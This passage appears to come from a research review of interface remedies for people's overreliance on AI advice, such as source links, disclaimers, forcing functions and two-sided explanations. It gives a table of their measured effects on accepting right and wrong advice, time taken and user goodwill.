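Only source links and the disclaimer made people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, and the disclaimer did so only on the logic questions. The evidence for links is stronger because it covers 12 questions, while the evidence for the disclaimer covers two. Highlighting and implicit answers mostly reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, and clarifying questions increased it.

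Forcing functions and two-sided explanations lie between these extremes. They reduce acceptance of right answers, but by less than they reduce acceptance of wrong ones. For a system that is right 80% of the time, a forcing function is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least roughly 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For two-sided explanations, the threshold is 2.3 to 2.7. The forcing-function figure comes from a task in which people chose ingredients with an AI that wrote no arguments, so it may be too low for a system that does.

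The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the same advice without the remedy. For two-sided explanations, the comparison is with a one-sided rationale. An empty cell means nobody measured the effect or no result is available. Critiques have no row because no experiment on them compared acceptance of a rationale with and without a critique.

| Remedy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Time | Goodwill |
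|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links, bare answer | −10 | +6 | +11 seconds if right, +30 if wrong | Answers rated better justified |
| Links beside an explanation | −6 | +2 | +13 seconds if right, +23 if wrong | Right answers rated better justified |
| Evidence in the same window | | | | |
| Forcing functions | −16 | About −5 | +30 seconds for the waiting version | Rated more complex |
| Disclaimer | Fell on logic, no clear gain on jars | Rose on logic, no clear gain on jars | | |
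| Highlighted words | Fell on logic | Seemed to fall | | Worse opinion of the advice |
| Implicit answer | Fell on both tasks | Seemed to fall | Significantly longer | |
| Two-sided explanation | −11 and −21 in two experiments | −6 and −14 | | |
| Clarifying questions | +13 | +15 | −26 seconds reviewing, not counting the questions | More satisfied |
| Declining to answer | | +15 for self-rated experts, −5 for others | | Less mental effort for self-rated experts |
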